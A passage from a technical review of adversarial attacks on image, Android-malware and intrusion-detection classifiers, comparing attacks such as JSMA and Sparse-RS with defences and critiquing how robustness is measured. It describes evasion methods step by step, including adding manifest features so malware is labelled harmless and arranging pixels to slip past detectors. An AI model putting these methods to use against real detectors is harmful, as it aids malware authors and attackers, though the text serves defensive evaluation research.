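Aung, Fadila and colleagues (2017) included saliency-map examples in a test of this kind in *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection*. Their attacker made no queries but had the GTSRB training data and trained a simpler network on it. JSMA succeeded in 82% of 1,806 targeted attempts on the simpler network, changing 1.74% of the pixels on average. The researchers then tested a deeper network, which was 98.77% accurate on ordinary signs and 50.89% accurate on a mixture of JSMA and FGSM examples.

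The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two attacks. FGSM probably accounts for most of the drop, because 23,000 FGSM examples were made at each of 30 strengths, and the paper's JSMA attack stopped as soon as it had fooled the simpler network.

After defensive distillation and training on adversarial examples, the deeper network labelled 91.46% of the altered test images correctly. However, Aung and colleagues used the same simpler network to make both the test images and the training examples, and they describe no new attack on the defended network. The result shows that the defended network learned to handle examples from a familiar source. The Google result is a reason to doubt that it would do as well against examples made with a substitute trained on the defended network's answers.

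### What a low transfer rate proves

*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) notes that many researchers have used the substitute attack to show that their defence is robust in a black-box setting. A high transfer rate is good evidence that the defence is weak, provided people can still read the images. A low rate shows only that these examples, made on this substitute, did not work, since the substitute may imitate the model poorly or the attack may have stopped too early.

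Testing only with examples made on another model can make an undefended model look more robust than it is. Zhong and Liu made sparse examples on a VGG-11 network for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 20 pixels, and tried them on a ResNet-18. Between 28.4% and 43.9% of the examples also fooled the ResNet-18. With direct access, the same attacks fool an undefended ResNet-18 on every image at that budget.

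Even when both networks had the same design, presumably as two separately trained copies, only 33.0% to 52.7% of the adversarial examples transferred. As the paper describes them, the attacks stop once they fool the first network, which probably lowered all of these rates.

Attacks that query the target can succeed far more often than attacks made on a different network. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) looked for a single 50×50-pixel patch that would make an ImageNet classifier give a chosen label to any photograph. Patches found by querying the target worked about 70% of the time, compared with 1.3% or 3.3%, depending on the attack, for patches made on a different network.

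A low transfer rate is more informative when compared with the rate for an undefended copy of the model. If a tester trains a new substitute for each model and the rate is much lower for the defended one, the defence has probably made transfer attacks harder. It may still do nothing against an attacker who queries the target directly.

### Random search as a check on gradients

Sparse-RS, the random search that Croce and colleagues introduced, needs no substitute and no derivatives. For a budget of k pixels, it works as follows:

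1. Choose k pixels at random and set each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Restore some of these pixels, and replace them with the same number of new ones in random extreme colours.
3. Query the target. If the loss is lower, keep the new set of pixels; otherwise, go back to the old one.
4. Repeat until the label is wrong or the queries run out, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

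In a non-targeted attack, the loss is usually the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The usual limit is 10,000 queries.

It may seem surprising that blind guessing works on large images. The attacker doesn't need the best k features, though, only k fairly good ones. For a linear classifier with d on-off features, Croce and colleagues prove that swapping one feature at a time finds k features from among the m most useful in an expected number of queries below

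(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

A 224×224-pixel ImageNet image has 150,528 colour components. If any 50 from the most useful tenth are enough, the bound is just under 3,000 queries, whereas measuring every component separately would take about 150,000. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide.

Sparse-RS raised the error rate of an undefended ImageNet VGG network to 98.2% by changing 50 pixels. A simplified white-box JSMA, which follows the gradient of a single loss and doesn't search pixel pairs, raised it to only 42.6%. The same attack reached 49.6% when it estimated the gradient from queries, so exact derivatives gave it no advantage.

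Random search is also useful when a defender has the parameters but can't get usable gradients. Two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, run 50 steps of optimisation, repeated 1,000 times, for every prediction, so their gradients take too much computation. An earlier black-box attack that could change 12 pixels had produced error rates of 31% and 23%. On 100 test images, the random-search attack Sparse-RS raised them to 55% and 51%.

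The clearest case among sparse defences is sAT, the CIFAR-10 model trained on fresh sPGD examples. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested it with both versions of sPGD and with Sparse-RS. The table gives its robust accuracy under the stronger version of sPGD and under Sparse-RS. The 20-pixel test used 2,000 images, and the other tests used 1,000.

| Pixels the attacker may change | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
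|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger sPGD version | 80.1% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | 73.0% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |

At 20 pixels, a tester who relied on sPGD would report more than twice the robust accuracy measured under Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu found almost the same gap on the full test set, with 75.3% under sPGD and 36.2% under Sparse-RS, and attribute it to gradient masking. The model was trained against sPGD, which may have made its gradients less useful to that attack as well as making it more resistant to sparse changes. The gap is smaller for sTRADES, with 80.5% under sPGD and 61.4% under Sparse-RS.

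The sPGD row looks suspicious even without the comparison. Letting the attacker change six times as many pixels should make the attack much easier, but it lowers robust accuracy by only 8 points.

sPGD is sometimes a stronger attack than Sparse-RS. On a defended ImageNet transformer, with a budget of 50 pixels, sPGD reduced robust accuracy to 30.5%, compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu also found that Sparse-RS does much worse than sPGD on most models with fewer than about 1,000 queries. This is one reason sAA, the standard ensemble, includes both attacks.

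A service that returns only labels, or that blocks users after a few hundred queries, would stop Sparse-RS in this form. The substitute attack could still work against such a service because it needs only labels. Papernot and colleagues used it to fool models hosted by Amazon and Google after 800 queries each, with transfer rates of 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google.

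## Malware and network traffic

A malware detector often receives a program as a long list of features, each set to 1 if the program has some property, such as asking for access to the camera, and 0 if it doesn't. Many attacks designed for images make little sense on such data. FGSM, for example, changes every feature by a small amount, but these features can only be 0 or 1. JSMA with a step size of 1 fits better because it changes only a few features and switches each one fully between 0 and 1. The sparse budget is then the number of properties the attacker has to add or remove.

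Attacks that work with continuous values have to round their results, which can undo the attack. If an attack raises ten features from 0 to 0.3, rounding to the nearest whole number returns all ten to 0. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) measured this loss on Android detectors in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. A Carlini-Wagner attack fooled an undefended detector 49.45% of the time with the better of two common rounding methods, and every time with a rounding method designed for the purpose.

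### Keeping the program working

A malware author has to keep the program working, whereas someone who alters an image has to keep it recognisable. The malware author's only goal is to have the malware labelled harmless. With two classes, a targeted attack is the same as a non-targeted one.

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted JSMA to these conditions in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. Each round of their attack goes as follows:

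1. Compute the derivative of the "harmless" probability with respect to every feature.
2. Set aside the features that the program already has and any whose addition could interfere with it.
3. Switch on the remaining feature with the largest positive derivative.
4. Stop if the detector now labels the program harmless, if the attack has added 20 features, or if no remaining derivative is positive.

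The attack needs no pair search, because it works on probabilities.

The add-only rule can exclude the changes that would help an attacker most. Suppose removing a suspicious function call would raise the "harmless" probability by 0.3, and adding an unused permission would raise it by 0.05. The malware may need the call, so the attacker has to add the permission and then look for more features like it.

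Grosse and colleagues allowed additions only to the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its components and the permissions it requests. Adding an entry there takes one line and doesn't change the app's code. This makes the altered apps plausible, but the researchers changed only the feature lists and don't report building or running any of the apps.

### The 2016 Android study

The data came from DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious Android apps described by 545,333 binary features. About 234,000 of the features describe the manifest. The average malicious app has only 62 features, so adding 20 changes its feature list substantially, even though it takes little work.

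Grosse and colleagues trained networks with one to four hidden layers and varied the share of malware in the training batches. They used a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each in most of the later tests. The success rate in the table is the share of correctly detected malware that the network labelled harmless after the attack.

| Malware in training batches | Accuracy | Malware missed | False alarms | Attack success rate | Average features added |
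|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98.35% | 9.73% | 1.29% | 63.08% | 14.52 |
| 40% | 96.60% | 8.13% | 3.19% | 64.01% | 14.84 |
| 50% | 95.93% | 6.37% | 3.96% | 69.35% | 13.47 |

Accuracy is a poor measure of detection here, because a classifier that called every app harmless would be right 95.7% of the time. The share of malware detected, which can be calculated from the other columns, is more useful. For the network in the last row, it fell from about 94% before the attack to about 29% after it.

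Across all the networks, the attack's success rate ranged from 35.31% to 84.05%. The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 50%, but its table lists three networks below that. Networks trained on a higher share of malware tended to be harder to fool, though the three networks above show the opposite trend.

### Fewer features, softer labels and retraining

The researchers first tried to protect the detector by training it on fewer features, so that the attacker would have fewer to manipulate. This generally made the detector easier to fool. When they trained only on manifest features, the attack's success rate rose to as much as 99%. A network with fewer features relies more heavily on each one, and the attacker could add any of the manifest features.

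Defensive distillation helped more, lowering the attack's success rate from 64% to 38.5% in the best case, where 40% of the training data was malware. However, the distilled networks missed considerably more malware. For the network trained on 50% malware, the false alarm rate also rose from 4% to 6.4%, which would add about 3,000 false alarms in a collection the size of DREBIN.

The improvement may also be partly an artifact of the attack. The attack follows the derivatives of probabilities and stops when none is positive, so it may have failed on the distilled networks for that reason, as JSMA did on images. A test using logits would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

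For adversarial training, Grosse and colleagues made 20, 100 or 250 adversarial examples and labelled them as malware. They mixed these with harmless apps, apparently so that the adversarial examples made up the same share of the batch as malware had in each network's original training (30%, 40% or 50%). They then trained each network on that single batch and attacked it again.

In the 30% case, 100 examples lowered the success rate from 73% to 67%. With 250 examples, it rose to as much as 79% in both the 30% and 40% cases. In the 50% case, 250 examples lowered it from 69% to 68%, and fewer barely changed it. Grosse and colleagues plot the retrained networks' rates of missed malware but don't discuss whether retraining worsened ordinary detection.

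The paper concludes that retraining consistently helps if the number of examples is right, but the evidence is thin. The 30% network starts at 73% in this experiment but at 63.08% in the main results. These two supposedly comparable networks differ by ten points, while the best improvement from retraining was six. One extra batch is also very little adversarial training, so the result is weak evidence of what full adversarial training would do.

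### Watching what a program does

Malware authors often pack or encrypt their files, which hides the contents from a detector that reads a file without running it. A dynamic detector runs the file in an emulator and records its behaviour. Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested defences for such detectors in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*.

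The researchers used 2,373,671 Windows files, with 580,756 set aside for testing. An emulator recorded the text that each file unpacked into memory and the system functions it called. From these records, they selected 50,000 on-off features, including sequences of three consecutive calls. Their undefended networks mislabelled between 1.14% and 1.21% of the test files.

The attacker had full white-box access and changed one feature per round, recomputing the Jacobian each time. One version removed features that indicated malware, another added features that indicated harmless software, and a third alternated between the two. For comparison, the researchers also ran each version with randomly chosen features. Removing features generally worked better than adding them, and choosing them with the Jacobian worked better than choosing at random.

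Removing behaviour from malware is harder than adding it, which helps defenders somewhat. The malware author has to find another way to do the same damage, such as writing data to a file instead of the Windows registry. Stokes and colleagues assumed that this was always possible. They didn't alter any actual malware, and acknowledge that removing important malicious content could leave a harmless program.

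Another problem is that the attack in the study treated the sequence features as independent, although an attacker can't change one without affecting others. If a program calls functions A, B, C and D in that order, it has the sequences ABC and BCD. Inserting a call to X after B removes both and creates ABX, BXC and XCD.

The study compared three defences, none of which trained on adversarial examples:

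- An ensemble of three or five networks that decide by majority vote was the hardest to fool, and five networks did better than three.
- Distillation came second, and a temperature of 10 gave more protection than a temperature of 2.
- Weight decay helped little. Its best version was easier to fool than the undefended networks.

None of the defences reduced ordinary accuracy much, although stronger weight decay generally lowered the share of malware detected. Extra hidden layers also made the networks harder to fool.

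The ensemble's lead is hard to interpret because a majority vote has no useful derivative, and the paper doesn't explain how the attack combined the member networks' derivatives. A poor method of combining them would make the ensemble look stronger than it is.

### Traffic that could not exist

Network intrusion detectors usually work on records that summarise a connection, with features such as its duration, the number of bytes sent and the protocol. These features depend on one another. A common format uses three on-off features for the protocol, so a TCP connection is (1, 0, 0) and a UDP connection is (0, 1, 0). If JSMA switches on the UDP feature of a TCP record, the result is (1, 1, 0), which describes no possible connection. Even if the attack correctly changes the protocol to (0, 1, 0), it may also have to change the service feature, since some services run only over TCP.

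In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Grini, Taheri and colleagues measured how often attacks produce traffic records with impossible combinations of values. They attacked a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a standard set of traffic records, and discarded every invalid adversarial example. For some attacks, up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid. They judged JSMA the most practical of the seven attacks because it changes few features, whereas FGSM and PGD tend to change all of them.

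The study also tested the adversarial examples on other detectors. The table gives the study's severity score, which measures how badly the examples affect a detector, before and after the invalid records were removed.

| Detector | JSMA, all | JSMA, valid only | PGD, all | PGD, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.32 | 25.55 | 53.80 | 1.70 |
| Decision tree | 36.99 | 23.29 | 37.96 | 2.35 |
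| Random forest | 41.61 | 4.27 | 48.03 | 4.27 |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.39 | 44.13 | 38.42 | 0.85 |
| Convolutional network | 23.83 | 9.98 | 54.38 | 0.16 |

PGD looked at least as strong as JSMA on all five detectors until the filter removed its impossible records. After filtering, JSMA kept much more of its effect than PGD on four of the five. Some filtered scores are identical across attacks, so the exact values may be unreliable.

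The filter discards invalid examples after the attack has finished, but a real attacker would look for valid changes from the start, so the filtered result does not show that the rules themselves protect a detector. *NetDiffuser* (2026) cites an earlier study that adapted JSMA to network features and found that network constraints did not make detectors much more robust. The two findings are compatible if ordinary attacks rarely produce valid traffic but an adapted attack can find it.

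### Detectors trained on JSMA examples

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 trained intrusion detectors on JSMA examples, in effect using fixed augmentation. All three tested the defended detectors on stored data, but none took the last and most important step, which is to run a new attack on them.

The largest study is *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* by Alatawi (2026). It uses 6.3 million traffic records, 82% of them normal, from a collection that combines several intrusion datasets. Alatawi made adversarial examples from malicious records using JSMA and seven other attacks with full access to one neural network, then tested them in a black-box attack on fourteen other detectors.

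The fifteen undefended detectors averaged 89% balanced accuracy on clean records and 79% when the test included adversarial examples. The share of malicious records they detected fell from 87% to 67%. JSMA was among the attacks that transferred least well.

The best defence was an ensemble of decision trees trained to classify records as normal, malicious or adversarial. It classified only 3% of the adversarial examples as normal, and none of those made with JSMA. The figure for undefended detectors is 56% in the body of the paper but 41% in the abstract. The ensemble's balanced accuracy was 98% on a mixture of all three classes.

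These excellent results are for familiar examples, since the training and test examples came from the same eight attacks on the same network. A second classifier could tell which attack had made an example 97% of the time, so the examples evidently carry recognisable traces of the attack method, which the ensemble may have learned to spot. An attack designed against the ensemble might not leave these traces. Alatawi also states that the study altered features rather than packets, so nobody knows how many of the altered records could be real traffic.

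Results from Awad, Zakaria and Hassan (2025), in *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness*, allow a closer look at what the adversarial examples contribute. Their neural network was 98.11% accurate on clean records from CIC-IDS2017, a dataset with 15 classes of traffic. They made adversarial examples on a separate substitute network and compared several defences. The table gives the accuracy on those examples. BIM is a version of FGSM that takes many small steps.

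| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Random noise | Smoothed labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 81% | 81.47% | 81.59% | 81.25% |
| FGSM | 54.5% | 80.85% | 80.23% | 83.71% |
| BIM | 45% | 80.49% | 80.22% | 82.75% |
| PGD | 46% | 80.75% | 80.66% | 82.91% |
| DeepFool | 53% | 80.47% | 80.21% | 81.71% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 36% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on JSMA examples by less than half a percentage point. It improved accuracy far more against the other attacks, but so did training on random noise, and both defences also used smoothed labels. Smoothed labels alone did better than adversarial training against every attack except JSMA. The results therefore provide no evidence that the adversarial examples themselves helped.

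To keep the altered traffic functional, Awad and colleagues removed the 20 features that a tree-based classifier ranked as most important and attacked the remaining 58. But the ranking measures how much each feature helps to identify an intrusion, not whether a connection needs it to work. They didn't check whether the altered records could exist.

In the third study, on water treatment, Mustafa and colleagues reported 95% accuracy. The model with that accuracy detected at most 34,060 of 53,900 attack records, or 63%. A random forest trained on the same JSMA examples detected none and was still 88% accurate, because 88% of the records were normal. The paper describes no check that the altered sensor readings were physically possible.

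### What a fresh attack finds

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed σ-binary, a white-box attack for binary features, and ran it on eight Android malware detectors, some of them adversarially trained. None of the detectors is known to have been trained on JSMA examples, but the study shows how much a new attack can change estimates of a detector's robustness. The most robust detector was PAD-SMA. In earlier tests, 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of feature changes had succeeded against it at most 16.55% of the time.

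σ-binary succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changed features, 89.79% with up to 50 and 94.56% with no limit. Two other adversarially trained detectors resisted small changes fairly well, but without a limit the attack succeeded 99.45% and 96.62% of the time. PAD-SMA still offers some protection against an attacker who can change only a few features, at the price of more computation and more mistakes on harmless apps.

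This study, too, attacked feature lists rather than apps. A 2025 competition, described in *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), tested detectors against both kinds of attack. One track altered the lists, and another altered the app files while keeping the malware working. Detectors had to raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless apps, so they couldn't do well by flagging everything. The winning detector, also called DeepTrust, passes each app through a sequence of networks trained in different ways, including adversarial training adapted to on-off features. It beat the next-best entry by up to 266% in relative terms on altered lists and up to 217% on altered apps.

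Defenders can also train on working malware, but so far this has made it harder to use fresh examples that match the current model. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes both kinds of training. One computes new PGD changes to the features for every training batch. The other uses features from programs rewritten by an attack called MalGuise. The defender has to make those programs in advance by attacking the undefended detector.

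## Finding weak inputs and detecting attacked ones

Defenders can also use saliency maps without retraining the classifier. Papernot and colleagues used theirs to estimate which images are easiest to attack, and noticed that the attack leaves a trace in the images it alters.

### Hardness

How easily JSMA changes a digit's label depends on both the original digit and the target. In the 90,000 attempts on MNIST test images, the labels of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to change, and those of 0, 2 and 8 were harder. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach and 1 and 7 were very hard. This is plausible for an attack that only brightens pixels, because extra white pixels can turn a 1 into an 8 but can't erase parts of an 8 to leave a 1.

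Success rate and distortion (the share of pixels changed) each describe part of this. Hardness combines them for a source class s and a target class t:

H(s,t) = ∫ ε(s,t,τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and ε is the average distortion at that success rate. The researchers ran the attack with nine limits on distortion, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, making 9,000 attempts at each. They then approximated the integral by

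H(s,t) ≈ Σₖ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) · (εₖ₊₁ + εₖ) / 2

Suppose three limits give success rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, with average distortions of 1%, 2% and 3%. The hardness is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6.

The formula can understate hardness for defended networks because its integral covers only the success rates that the attack reached. If the success rates for another pair are only 0%, 10% and 20%, with distortions of 1%, 3% and 6%, its hardness is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.65. This is lower than the first pair's score, even though the attack usually fails on the second pair. The weakness probably made little difference in 2015, when JSMA nearly always succeeded, but a defender should check the success rates before comparing hardness values.

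The researchers also tracked the probabilities during the attacks. On the harder pairs, JSMA needed more changes to leave the source class, but about the same number after that to reach the target. They link this to the classifier being more confident about some source classes than others.

### Adversarial distance

Measuring hardness takes thousands of attacks. Adversarial distance is an attempt to predict it from the first saliency map alone, before the attack changes anything. For an image X with M features,

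A(X,t) = 1 − (1/M) · (number of features with S(X,t)[i] > 0)

where S is the JSMA score, which is zero for any feature that fails the sign conditions. Take an image with four pixels:

| Pixel | α (target class) | β (other classes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

Two of the four scores are above zero, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A distance close to 1 means few pixels look useful to the attacker, so the image should be hard to push into class t. The distances to all nine wrong classes can be computed from one Jacobian.

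As evidence, Papernot and colleagues averaged the distance over 1,000 MNIST images for each pair of classes, counting pairs of pixels instead of single ones. They compared the resulting grid with the grid of hardness values and judged that the two agreed. They also tried more complex predictors, some based on second derivatives, but found the simple count accurate enough.

The paper gives no correlation between the two grids, and class averages are weak support for the use a defender would care about most, which is finding the individual images that are easy to attack. A defender who knows that 1s are easier to attack than 0s still doesn't know which 1s to worry about. To show that distance identifies those images, the researchers would have had to compare each image's distance with the number of pixels needed to fool the network on it.

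### Why the robustness score proves nothing

The paper goes on to propose a score for the whole network F, the smallest distance found over a large set of images and all their wrong classes:

R(F) = min over (X,t) of A(X,t)

The count ignores how much each pixel matters, so its minimum is not necessarily the worst case that a guarantee needs. In the four-pixel example, pixel 4 counts as much as pixel 1, although its score is 200 times smaller.

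Two simple linear classifiers show how misleading the distance can be. Each is given an all-black image of 784 pixels, and the correct class leads by 1. In the first, brightening one particular pixel cuts the lead by 2, and the other pixels have no effect. The distance is 1 − 1/784, or 0.999, yet changing that one pixel changes the label. In the second, brightening any one pixel cuts the lead by 0.001. The distance is 0, the worst possible value, but turning the whole image white cuts the lead by only 0.784, so the label stays the same.

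The distance has further problems on real networks. It uses only the derivatives computed before the attack starts, although these change as the attack proceeds. It considers only brightening, so it can miss attacks that darken pixels. If it is computed from a distilled network's probabilities, derivatives that have rounded to zero produce a distance of 1 on images where a better attack can still succeed. The minimum distance also covers only the images in the sample. The distance is therefore a heuristic for deciding which inputs to examine first.

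### Specks in the image

The same paper suggested detecting attacked digits by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. This sum was always higher for attacked digits than for ordinary ones. An isolated white pixel on a black background differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours, so it adds 4 to the sum, and 32 such pixels add 128.

Papernot and colleagues gave no threshold, detection rate or false alarm rate, and they warned that there was no reason to assume the method would work reliably elsewhere. An attacker could also choose pixels that change the sum less. A new white pixel that touches a white stroke on one side adds only 2, and one that touches white on two sides adds nothing.

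*Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a more developed detector that also uses these specks. It simplifies ("squeezes") the image, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the two sets of probabilities. One squeezer, a median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. This removes a lone white pixel among black ones, while the edges of objects mostly remain. Reducing the number of shades works well against faint changes but poorly against JSMA, because the pixels it changes are often fully black or white already.

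The detector adds up the absolute differences between the model's class probabilities before and after squeezing, which gives a score from 0 to 2. If a two-class model's probabilities change from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.2), the score is 1.4. The detector uses several squeezers, takes the highest score and flags the image if that score exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using only clean images, so that at most 5% of them would exceed it.

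They tested targeted JSMA with two choices of target: the next class in order, and the class that the model considered least likely. These are the results for attacks that had fooled the classifier:

| Data | Detected, next class | Detected, least likely class | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 88.5% | 4.93% |

The samples were small. The CIFAR-10 rates fit 41 detections out of 49 and 46 out of 52.

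On CIFAR-10, the detector caught more of the examples from the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack (98.1% and 100%) than from JSMA, perhaps because JSMA stops as soon as the label changes. JSMA's examples had an average confidence of about 40%, compared with 98% for the Carlini-Wagner examples. If the classifier still gives the true class a probability of 0.4 on the altered image and squeezing restores it to 1, the score is 1.2, barely above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14.

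When attacks are rare, a 5% false alarm rate can also mean that most alarms are false. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 inputs contain 100 attacks. The CIFAR-10 detector would catch about 85 of them and raise about 4,900 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

None of those attacks was designed to evade the detector. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) adapted the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to do so by adding a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities before and after squeezing. The attack then searched for images that fooled the classifier without triggering the detector. It succeeded every time against an earlier configuration of feature squeezing.

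The designers of feature squeezing repeated the attack on their own MNIST model, with a much lower alarm threshold. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, 44% when the target was the next class and 24% when the target was the least likely class. Making one squeezer's cutoff random lowered these rates to about 17%, 16% and 8%, but an attacker who prepared for several cutoffs at once raised them to about 47%, 35% and 29%.

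*Feature Squeezing* argues that the unlimited attack is unrealistic because many of its images were hard to recognise. Capping the change to each pixel at 0.3 cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 1%. This result doesn't show that a classifier is safe from saliency-map attacks, because the cap rules out the large pixel changes that define them.

A fairer test would limit the number of pixels and let the attacker choose them with the filter in mind. In the 2×2 median filter used here, two white pixels out of four are enough to keep the result white, so an attacker could place the changes side by side. The paper doesn't report such a test.

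### USAD: testing a batch of inputs

Some detectors judge inputs in groups instead of one at a time. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested an early version of this idea on attacks including JSMA. A recent detector, USAD (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer.

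USAD measures how widely these features spread across each set. It also adds small random noise to every image several times and measures how the features change, since adversarial examples often lie near a class boundary and may be less stable. It combines the two measurements into one score. To test whether the score is suspiciously high, it repeatedly shuffles the clean and incoming images together and recalculates it. USAD raises an alarm if the original score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, which keeps false alarms on clean batches to about 5%.

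On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues tested USAD against sPGD, the sparse attack used in sAT and sTRADES, with budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. USAD detected every 50-image batch at all four budgets. The paper does not describe adapting these sparse attacks to the detector.

The researchers did adapt a different attack, PGD, to fool the classifier while keeping USAD's number low, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. USAD still detected 81.8% of batches of ten images and all batches of 30 or more. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to sparse attacks, which can make much larger changes to a few pixels.

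Attacks are also harder to detect when mixed with ordinary users' images. With unadapted PGD and batches of 50, USAD detected 90% of batches when 60% of the images were clean, but only 35% when 80% were clean. It would therefore usually miss ten attacked images in a batch of 50. An alarm also doesn't show which images were attacked, and a harmless change in the incoming data, such as a new camera, could set it off.

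### Proving that no sparse change works

Unlike detectors and adversarial distance, certified defences are meant to prove that changing up to k pixels of a given image cannot alter the classifier's label, whatever the attack.

One way is to replace the network's output with a linear lower bound, which, unlike a derivative, holds for every image within the budget. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, show that adding up the k most harmful pixel contributions gives the bound's exact worst case. Suppose the bound puts the correct class 2 points ahead, and the five most harmful pixels can reduce this lead by 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Changing any three pixels leaves a lead of at least 0.5, which proves the label safe for k = 3. Changing five could reduce the bound to −0.1, but the label may still be safe because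 the bound may be too pessimistic.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) handles such undecided cases by splitting them. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, too many to check one by one, so FocusBranch tries to prove large groups of sets safe at once. It splits any group it can't prove safe into smaller ones with tighter bounds, and gives the last undecided sets to an exact solver.

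The clearest result is for a small convolutional MNIST network with 3,604 neurons, which labelled 94 of 100 test images correctly. A sparse attack made it misclassify 27 of those by changing at most five pixels, and FocusBranch proved the other 67 safe, in 49 seconds each on average. The network's robust accuracy on these images at five pixels is therefore exactly 67%. At six pixels, 62 images survived the attack and FocusBranch proved 55 of them safe within its 30-minute limit, so robust accuracy is between 55% and 62%.

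This method still cannot handle larger problems. On a CIFAR-10 network of similar size, Deng and colleagues limited the attack to only three pixels and proved four of ten images safe.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, avoid analysing the network at all. Their classifier hides all but k randomly chosen pixels, labels what remains, repeats this many times and takes a vote. An attacker who alters ρ pixels can affect a vote only if at least one of them is among the k visible ones. For an image with d pixels, the probability of that is

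Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. No class can gain or lose more than this share of the vote, so the label is safe if the winner's share minus Δ is still above one half.

With 45 of 784 pixels visible and eight altered, Δ is about 0.38, so a digit that gets more than 88% of the vote is safe. Levine and Feizi certified over half the MNIST test images against any change of up to eight pixels, with an overall accuracy of about 97%. Because they estimate the vote from a sample, each certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

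The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of altered pixels grows. With 45 visible pixels, Δ passes one half at 12 altered pixels, so even a unanimous vote can't certify that many. Showing fewer pixels strengthens the guarantee but gives the classifier less information. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) applied the method to CIFAR-10, allowing for 25 altered pixels. With 25 pixels visible, the method labelled 68.28% of images correctly and certified 13.28%, at 95% confidence. With 50 visible, accuracy rose to 74.68% and the certified share fell to zero.

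The measured robust accuracy of sTRADES at 20 pixels is much higher, but it could fall if someone finds a better attack, as it did with GRS.
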